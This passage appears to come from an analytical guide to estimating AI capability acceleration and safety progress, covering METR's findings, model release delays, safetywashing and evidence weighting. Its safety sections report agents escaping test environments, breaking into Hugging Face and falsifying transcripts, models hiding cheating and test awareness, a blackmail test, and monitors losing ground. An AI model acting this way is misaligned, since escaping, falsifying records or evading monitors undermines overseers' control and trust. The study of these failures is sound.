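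Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos and was only one point above the line, within the normal error. Mythos was also a larger model than any Opus. Outsiders could reasonably conclude that Anthropic got a one-time jump from the larger model and was otherwise improving at its usual pace.

Data from one model could not show whether the outside estimates were right. In its test report for Mythos, Anthropic calculated an acceleration of 1.86 times if the faster period began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. The lower figure is almost the same as METR's, but in April it depended heavily on Mythos.

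A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration predict about the same score for Mythos but different scores for later models. Suppose the old pace was 13.6 points a year and Anthropic moved to 1.9 times that pace in October 2025. The gap between its best models and the old trend would grow by 12.2 points a year. It would be about 6 points by April 2026, which is where Mythos was, and about 12 points by October 2026. After a one-time jump, the gap would still be about 6 points in October 2026.

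The unreleased models allowed METR to test whether Mythos had been a one-time jump. Anthropic's test report for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of about 1.7. If Mythos had been a one-time jump, adding newer models should have lowered that figure, because the jump would be spread over a longer period. When METR added them, the figure rose to 1.9.

This calculation is only a rough guide to METR's, because the two baselines differ. METR measured the old pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's line continued to February 2026, so it includes about four months that METR counted as part of the faster period.

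#### Ord's estimate of 1.4

Toby Ord accepts that progress is faster, but only by a factor of about 1.4. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain that should not count towards the trend. A calculation from the figures above gives a similar result. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would gain 25.8 points in a year. Subtracting 5.8 for Mythos leaves 20 points, about 1.5 times the old yearly gain of 13.6.

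The adjustment is fair only if the earlier period had no similar jumps. If Anthropic also moved to larger models between March 2024 and October 2025, an analyst should remove the jumps from both periods or from neither. METR's finding that training compute had not grown faster than before counts against Ord's reading, but outsiders can't check the compute figures.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a different reply. He says METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR also says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This reply is persuasive to people who trust METR's judgement. For anyone who wants to use only evidence they can inspect, 1.4 is a reasonable estimate, within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

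### Comparisons with rivals and the choice of tasks

Ramez Naam argued in April that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies. He converted Mythos's score to Epoch's public scale and found that Mythos had taken Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, but that this did not amount to faster progress for the industry. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the conversion meant much. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was valid but that Claude models should still be judged against earlier Claude models, because they share weaknesses on the index.

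METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. If rivals had done so, Claude's gains would look too small by comparison. If Anthropic was catching up, METR's figure would still describe Anthropic's recent pace, but it would be a poor guide to the future, because a company that is behind can copy what others have shown to work, and this gets harder once it is in the lead.

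The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on it and, according to 80,000 Hours, came away convinced. His change of mind is more informative than agreement from someone who already believed METR. But public data doesn't include the unreleased models, so his check can't directly confirm the latest part of the speed-up.

The baseline is another possible source of error. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than measured, the acceleration factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The frontier as a whole was moving quickly at that time. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best public ECI scores to April 2024, one month after METR's baseline begins. If Anthropic was improving slowly then, it had more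 catching up to do afterwards.

All these figures also come from tasks that are easy to grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such tests overstate agents' real-world ability. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has released less detail, so his argument can't show whether Anthropic's progress on messier work has doubled too.

The index may also understate progress. METR found that the index's growth had sometimes lagged behind real-world effects. For instance, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not begun to rise much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Saturated tests would produce this pattern.

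### How the earlier estimates compare

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Other estimates covered how much AI was helping researchers. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In July, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's code output to estimate a speed-up of more than 2 for an individual researcher, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

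| Estimate by | When made | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Before the Mythos announcement | about 1.6 | Research engineering |
| Greenblatt | Before METR's report | 1.15–1.3 | Overall progress in 2026 |
| Kwa | July | more than 2 | One researcher's output |
| Anthropic (Opus 5.5) | September | at least 1.5 | Its capability index |
| Anthropic (Haiku 5.5) | Before METR's report | about 1.7 | Its capability index |
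| METR | November | about 2 (1.3–3) | Overall progress on well-specified tasks |

Only Greenblatt's forecast is meant to measure the same thing as METR's, and it was much too low if METR is right. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong. The estimates for engineering and for individual researchers could both be accurate without progress having doubled, since uplift can be far larger than acceleration.

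People who had read Anthropic's test reports had less reason to be surprised. Mowshowitz notes that the company published a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is also small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's access therefore changed the best estimate of the rate only a little, but it made a one-time jump look much less likely and gave outsiders an informed estimate of how much AI was contributing.

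#### Anthropic's threshold

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR's later findings are compatible with that statement. In the example above, progress has doubled, but AI makes research only 1.7 times as fast as without AI.

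Anthropic also wrote in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR got 1.97 using the company's private numbers, but the data fit anything from 1.5 to 2.8, so they can't settle whether the speedup was below 2.

In its 10 November filing, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its threshold, citing its current pace and its expectations for its next models. The filing was for a share offering of up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

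A company selling shares may benefit from appearing to progress quickly, which is a reason to discount the statement. But the admission also obliged Anthropic to show that it was ready, because it had planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development more closely by the time it crossed the line. That obligation and METR's findings together make the statement fairly credible. It isn't a second measurement of the acceleration, though, because METR and Anthropic were working from much the same data.

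### How long models stay unreleased

Shlegeris gives several examples of delays in the Redwood Research essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* The table adds the three models that METR studied, with delays counted up to METR's report on 5 November.

| Model | Start of the delay | End of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Release, March 2023 | about 7 months |
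| o1 | Known to exist inside OpenAI, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | about 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use | Test results published, April 2026 | about 1 month |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | Still unreleased | 3–4 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | End of training, August–September 2026 | Still unreleased | 1–3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | End of training, September–October 2026 | Still unreleased | up to 2 months |

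The delays are not strictly comparable because they start at different points. OpenAI spent part of GPT-4's seven months on post-training and safety tests, when it had no finished product to release. For Mythos, Maheshwari and colleagues give at least six weeks of internal use before the announcement, slightly longer than Shlegeris's figure. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of a single model that may have been one of METR's three.

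When progress speeds up, outsiders miss more of it during a delay of the same length, so the gap between public and internal models can grow without any company becoming more secretive. At 13.6 points a year, a company's best internal model improves by 3.4 points in three months. At 1.9 times that pace, it improves by 6.5 points, which is more than Mythos's lead over the old trend.

A company may also get better results from a released model than its customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. His figure is offhand, but a tester with a small budget could easily underestimate what a developer can do with the same model.

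### What inside information is worth

Shlegeris also estimates the value of everything an employee knows. He imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball that shows what he would otherwise learn some months later. He guesses that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball were 2.5 months ahead. The company staff he asked gave a similar answer on average.

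He is an unusually well-informed outsider, since he talks to researchers at these companies all the time and hears rumours and occasional leaks. Someone who relies on published material would be further behind. But employees don't know everything either. Companies keep some projects secret from most of their staff, and employees at one company have to wait for news of the others like everyone else. Even the people who built ChatGPT did not foresee how the public would respond to it.

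Shlegeris considers knowledge of how companies train and safeguard their models the most useful kind of inside information, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do. He ranks technical secrets last but gives some examples that would have helped forecasters. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to divide compute between larger models and more training data before Google DeepMind published it. OpenAI also initially kept quiet about training models to reason step by step, which later proved very important.

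Technical secrets probably matter more for estimating progress than this ranking suggests. METR concluded that something other than faster growth in compute was driving Anthropic's speed-up, and Anthropic thought the details valuable enough to hide from competitors. Shlegeris was judging what would help make AI safe rather than what would help estimate progress. He also wrote that companies now release their models fairly quickly, but Model 2 had gone unreleased for more than three months when METR published.

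His figure of 2.5 months fits the rate of progress quite well, since Anthropic made most of the acceleration public within weeks of METR's report. It fits the causes of that progress much less well, because Anthropic may never publish the evidence behind METR's estimate of 80%, so seeing future public information early might not have revealed it.

Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink while competition forces companies to release models quickly. It could then grow a great deal if one company's AI sped up its research enough to put it safely ahead, because that company would no longer have to release its best models. California already requires developers to report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would make as much progress between reports as it used to make in almost six months.

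## Estimating progress in safety research

Developers also study how to make models behave as intended, how to catch them when they don't, and how to stop people from misusing them. Progress in this work is harder to estimate than progress in capability. A test can show that a model is able to solve a difficult problem, but a model that behaves well in a test may still behave badly elsewhere.

An absence of serious failures can mean that safety work has succeeded, or only that the model has not yet encountered a situation in which it would fail. If an auditor checks 30,000 tasks and finds no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of tasks). At that rate, a developer whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would have about 100 serious failures a day.

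Safety has no agreed scale comparable to a capability index, partly because researchers don't know how hard the problem will become. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, judged most current models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Ten months later, according to Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

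A method that used to work can also fail on a more capable model. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that when developers penalise cheating during training, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Developers therefore can't tell from a fall in observed cheating alone whether a model has stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

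An analyst should separately measure the effort that goes into safety research, the methods that work in experiments, the methods that developers use on deployed systems, and the safety of those systems.

### Staff, money and papers

In late 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, having already moved dozens (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is better evidence of effort, because a company can easily relabel staff, while delaying a model gives its rivals an advantage. The staff figure also includes security work, which protects models from theft but, unlike alignment work, doesn't make them behave better.

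Safety spending is harder to trace. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts Google DeepMind's total reported spending for 2024 at £1.3 billion, but warns that this leaves out most of the real cost, such as the computing for Gemini. Dividing even an accurate safety budget by that total would therefore greatly overstate safety's share of spending.

The easiest way to measure research effort is to count papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, or about 2.6 a month combined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also included work on reliability, and covered five companies and several leading universities up to March 2025. It classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers (12.5%) as safety or reliability research.

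These shares depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies published less research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. If a company publishes 20 safety papers and 180 others, safety's share is 10%. If it withholds 90 of the others to keep them from competitors, the share rises to 18% without any extra safety research.

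Publication counts can also understate safety research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify publications by their titles and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where it puts many of its safety posts. More product announcements would also lower the share, even if the amount of safety research stayed the same.

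Counts also give every item the same weight. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* leaves out unpublished research and anything published in another form, so it misses safeguards that a company built but never wrote up. Paper counts are a fair guide to the subjects a company will discuss in public, but they don't reliably show how much work it does on them.

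### Methods that exist but are not running

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now has a system that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

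That is a company's own judgement, after the fact, of how well its tool would have worked. If it is right, an outsider who had read only about the monitoring method would have judged the method correctly but overestimated how much protection it was providing. To avoid this mistake, an analyst should ask when a developer turned a safeguard on and what share of the developer's activity, including internal tests, it covers.

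METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and on the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry found no mention of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one, although the field had been producing papers for years.

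### Safety tests that measure capability

Some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put the benchmarks on the same scale. They used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Each model's value on this combination was its capability score.

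Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. With no ties, the formula for this *Spearman correlation* is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order in both rankings except that the two weakest swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

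Ren and colleagues adjusted the scores so that higher always meant safer. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
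| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Since the capability score explains 70.8% of the variation in the capability benchmarks, a typical capability benchmark should have a correlation of about 84% with it (√0.708). The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to that, so they tracked capability about as well as an ordinary capability test would. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. Ren and colleagues use *safetywashing* to mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

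More capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to contain more knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer could therefore have reported better scores on TruthfulQA for a model that was more dangerous overall.

Whether a test measures safety can depend on the formula used to score it. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasts, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, although it is just as well calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

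A safety property that correlates highly with capability will probably improve even without safety research. The property still matters, since people want truthful models however they come about. To find out what the research added, an analyst can compare a model with others of similar capability. If those models average 80% on a safety test and a new one scores 86%, at most six points of its score could be due to better safety methods, and even those could be noise if similar models often differ by that much.

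The correlations are also dated. The models tested ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, all far weaker than today's. A correlation can also change once developers train for the property being measured.

Ren and colleagues recommended reporting how strongly each new safety test correlates with capability, but the field still lacks more basic data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that there is no standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

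Developers have begun to rely less on fixed sets of questions. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes two additions to fixed tests: monitoring models during training and real work, and giving AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These methods come closer to measuring the behaviour that matters, but outsiders can't repeat them or calculate how their results correlate with capability.

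### What system cards and scorecards grade

A *system card* is the test report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2 include how often agents bypass explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles and take destructive actions. These results are some of the most direct public evidence about a model's behaviour, but the developer chooses the tests, and fixed tests mostly cover failures it already knows about. A lower failure rate may show only that the developer fixed those particular failures.

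Scorecards grade companies instead of models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The table also includes scores from the first edition (December 2024), as reported in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. "Existential safety" covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity.

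| Company | Score, 2024 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.75 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
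| DeepSeek | – | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

Critics object that such scorecards grade disclosure more than safety. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, made this complaint about the similar Foundation Model Transparency Index, saying it rewarded improvements that companies could easily make on paper. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Safety Index grades are based largely on public policies and companies' disclosures, and that only five of the nine companies answered the survey. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute itself attributed the gap between the leading companies and the others partly to limited disclosure.

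Ten of the 37 indicators are explicitly about sharing information. Without that category, the letter grades for the other five average about 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google DeepMind, so the top three stay in the same order. But this only partly answers the objection, because reviewers have to rely on disclosures in the other categories too. If two companies had identical safeguards and only one described them, that company would get the better grade.

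The rise in the leaders' scores since 2024 is also weak evidence that they have become safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) used 42 indicators, so the two editions are not strictly comparable. The 2026 reviewers say that over the same period Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and may benefit from low grades, although outside experts assign them. The index is most useful for checking whether a company has made a specific commitment and kept it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

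### Interpretability and Anthropic's change of priorities

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, instead of from what it writes. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its old goal of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. The team now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a shift that outsiders could largely have predicted.

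Early results in mechanistic interpretability were promising. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how in 2023 researchers learned to split a small model's activity into *features*, combinations of neurons that each seemed to represent a single concept. By 2024–2025, however, different teams were getting different features from the same model, and lie detectors based on features generally did no better than simpler ones.

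Effort still remained high. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online directory of safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers were working on this kind of interpretability, so an analyst who counted staff would have missed the trouble.

A rival team at Google DeepMind changed course first. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and their colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems. One of their examples was an attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from noticing when it was being tested. A simple adjustment to the model's activations worked best, despite all the work the field had put into finding features.

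Anthropic's own publications supported the same conclusion by May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the description must contain. The method produces readable text without first breaking the model into parts, and Anthropic had already used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

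The same month, *Circuits Updates* showed that the older approach still needed much improvement. Researchers assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. With the standard feature descriptions, it averaged 0.446, only 11% of the way from guessing to perfect. Information about what each feature connected to improved the average to 0.355, or 29% of the way. The groups were deliberately difficult, but auditors face the same problem when they need to know which of several similar features caused a model to misbehave.

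The October *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) had only one item, a better tool for reading out the concepts a model is using. One short update is weak evidence, but it fitted the pattern.

Lindsey says the change took place over the past year, so the announcement came well after it. An attentive outsider could have inferred the direction about seven months earlier, but probably not the 6-to-18-month horizon or how much of the work was already in use. Anthropic now bases some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey warns that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

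Whether this counts as progress depends on the measure. Researchers are still far from fully explaining a large model and, judging by their own announcements, are now less likely to do so soon. But interpretability is now used in working safeguards as well as experiments, which matters more for the safety of today's systems.

### When models recognise a test

Audits are weaker evidence when models can detect that they are being tested. OpenAI has published a chart in which newer and stronger models show more test awareness on every evaluation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*.

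One well-known test gives a model the chance to blackmail someone who is about to shut it down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the set-up and refuses. Anthropic's researchers could still make it attempt blackmail by strengthening a feature related to desperation, so its refusal in the test does not show how it would behave in every real situation.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested can greatly affect an audit's results. In this invented example, a safe model passes 95% of the time. An unsafe one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and always passes if it does.

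| How often models recognise the test | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 4.8 |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 1.6 |
| 80% of the time | 84% | 1.1 |

If an auditor initially thinks the model has a 50% chance of being safe, a pass on the same audit raises that estimate to 83% in the first row but only 53% in the last.

A test can make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models even though the failure rates were misleading.

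Auditors can look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it had not written this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who counts written remarks about tests should treat the total as a minimum estimate of test awareness.

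### Judging whether safety is keeping up

A safety method can improve every year and still lose ground if models become harder to control even faster. An analyst can check this one type of failure at a time:

1. Choose a specific failure, such as agents bypassing explicit restrictions, and count it per task.
2. Apply the same safety method to successive models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so on that measure monitoring lost ground between the two.
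3. Compare each model with others of similar capability, to remove improvements that would have come anyway.
4. Find out whether the developer uses the method, and on what share of its internal and public activity.
5. Compare test results with behaviour in real use. If they differ, trust the tests for ranking models but not for failure rates.
6. Set any improvement against the growth in the number of tasks and in the damage that a single failure could do.

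A hypothetical developer's agents carry out a million tasks a month and seriously misbehave in 1 of every 10,000. A monitor misses 10% of these 100 failures, leaving ten undetected. A year later, better training has halved the rate to 1 in 20,000, but the new model writes down less of its reasoning, so the monitor misses 20% of failures. The agents also now carry out five million tasks a month, which results in 250 failures, 50 of them undetected.

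The rate of uncaught failures is 1 in 100,000 tasks in both years, so the new model's greater ability to evade the monitor has cancelled the gain from better training. The number of uncaught failures has risen fivefold. If the developer had published only the rate of misbehaviour, outsiders would have concluded that its systems had become twice as safe.

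## Combining the evidence and stating the estimate

Test scores, chip counts, job advertisements and company figures all bear on how far a developer has got, but people who have to act on them need a single estimate. An analyst can produce one in six steps:

1. Write a question that will have a definite answer.
2. List the rival explanations of the evidence.
3. Say in advance what each explanation predicts.
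4. Weigh the evidence.
5. State a probability and, separately, how good the evidence for it is.
6. Name what would change the estimate.

### Writing the question and the predictions

People with the same data can disagree about whether a developer is speeding up, because they can define "speeding up" differently. A more precise question is whether the developer's best models, released or not, improved at least 1.5 times as fast in 2026 as in 2024–25. The question should also specify who will settle it, when and how. For example, an outside auditor could settle it by June 2027 with private tests, so that training on familiar tests can't produce a "yes".

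Suppose the developer's latest model scores well above the old trend on public tests. At least four explanations fit this result, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Next model on public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting acceleration | Further above the old trend | Faster pace |
| One-time jump from a larger model | About as far above it | A jump, then the old pace |
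| Tuning to the public tests | Further above it, if the tuning continues | Old pace |
| Chance | Back near it | Old pace |

It is best to write this table before the next model comes out, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit a favourite explanation. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* did something similar in early 2025, describing a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and listing what the public would see on the fast one. Of the signs it listed, rapid growth in spending on data centres is easy to check, but it is harder to judge whether o3, an OpenAI model then awaiting release, turned out to be one that "consistently wows people".

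### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a formal version of this table, devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it "surprisingly effective" and "proven". The analyst puts the explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

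*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of how the method can go wrong. Explanation A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while explanation B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks higher because the method ignores the four pieces of evidence that support A. Suppose those four have likelihood ratios of 2, 2, 1.5 and 2 in A's favour, and the fifth has a ratio of 2 in B's favour. Multiplied together, the ratios favour A by 12 / 2, or six to one.

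Mandel and Tetlock (2018) point out in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that "consistent" is also ambiguous. One analyst may judge how probable the evidence is if the explanation is true, while another may judge how probable the explanation is given the evidence. In the earlier example of data-centre hiring, 60% of developers with a large project showed a burst of hiring, but only 25% of developers with a burst had such a project.

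Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. A randomly chosen half had just been trained in the method and had to use it, while the others worked as they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the detainee. If the facts were independent, the correct answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

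The analysts who used the method were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it. The method made analysts much better at judging which facts were useful, but it did not make their estimates more accurate.

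The experiment gave everyone the numbers and a complete list of explanations, so it did not test whether the method helps people think of new explanations, which is where it might help most. Most of the control group also drew up similar tables without being told to. According to Mandel and Tetlock, Heuer wrote that he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not exactly copy how agencies use the method, and to stick with common sense. Still, nothing in the results supports counting only the evidence against each explanation. An analyst can keep the table but fill it with probabilities.

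Simple arithmetic helped much more. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses five points. This reduced the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers reduced it to 9, with most of the benefit coming from the first two or three people. Part of the gain is mechanical, because averaging random answers also brought them closer to the truth. But averaging improved the ranking of the four tribes only when the answers came from the analysts.

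### A worked estimate

As an example with invented figures, suppose developers' progress sped up by at least half in three of ten comparable periods. The analyst therefore starts with a 30% probability of such a speedup, and then sees three signs.

| Sign | Probability if progress sped up by half | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model scores well above the old trend | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
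| A newsletter reports that the developer has sped up | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 56% |
| The developer's models improve much faster at paid freelance work | 60% | 20% | 3 | 79% |

The starting odds are 3:7. Multiplying them by 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 gives 27:7, a probability of 79%. With the same evidence, someone who started at 10% would end at 50%, and someone who started at 50% would end at 90%. The combined ratio of 9 is therefore worth publishing alongside the final probability, so that readers can apply it to their own starting probabilities.

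The calculation assumes that the signs are independent. If the newsletter's writer had seen only the same model's score, the report would add nothing to the first sign, and the report's ratio should be 1. The odds would then be 3:7 multiplied by 6, or 18:7, which is a probability of 72%.

The newsletter might also add a little evidence beyond the model's score. The analyst should then estimate how probable the newsletter's report was, given that the score was already public, if progress had sped up and if it had not. If the report was 1.2 times as probable in the first case as in the second, the probability that progress had sped up is about 76%.

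### How shared sources create false agreement

In November 2026 The Indian Express, NDTV, Infobae, KSL and ETV Bharat all reported that Anthropic was accelerating. Three of them used almost the same headline, a good clue that the reports had a common origin. All five were describing METR's investigation. An analyst who treated the reports as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability of acceleration from 30% to 99%. Counting the investigation once raises it to 56%.

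Shared data can be harder to notice than shared news. For example, Anthropic's statement to investors drew on much the same figures as METR's report.

Shared assumptions are an even harder problem. The CIA repeatedly estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first bomb in mid-1953, but these estimates did not support one another because they all depended on the same belief about Soviet uranium.

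Averaging forecasts also helps less when the forecasters have read the same reports. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging multiplies the typical error by √(r + (1 − r)/n). With ten forecasters, the average's typical error is 32% of one person's if their errors are independent and 74% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more forecasters cannot reduce it below about 71%.

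The best check is to trace every report back to whoever made the original observation. If that is impossible, the analyst can calculate the estimate with and without the doubtful report and publish both results.

### Putting a probability into words

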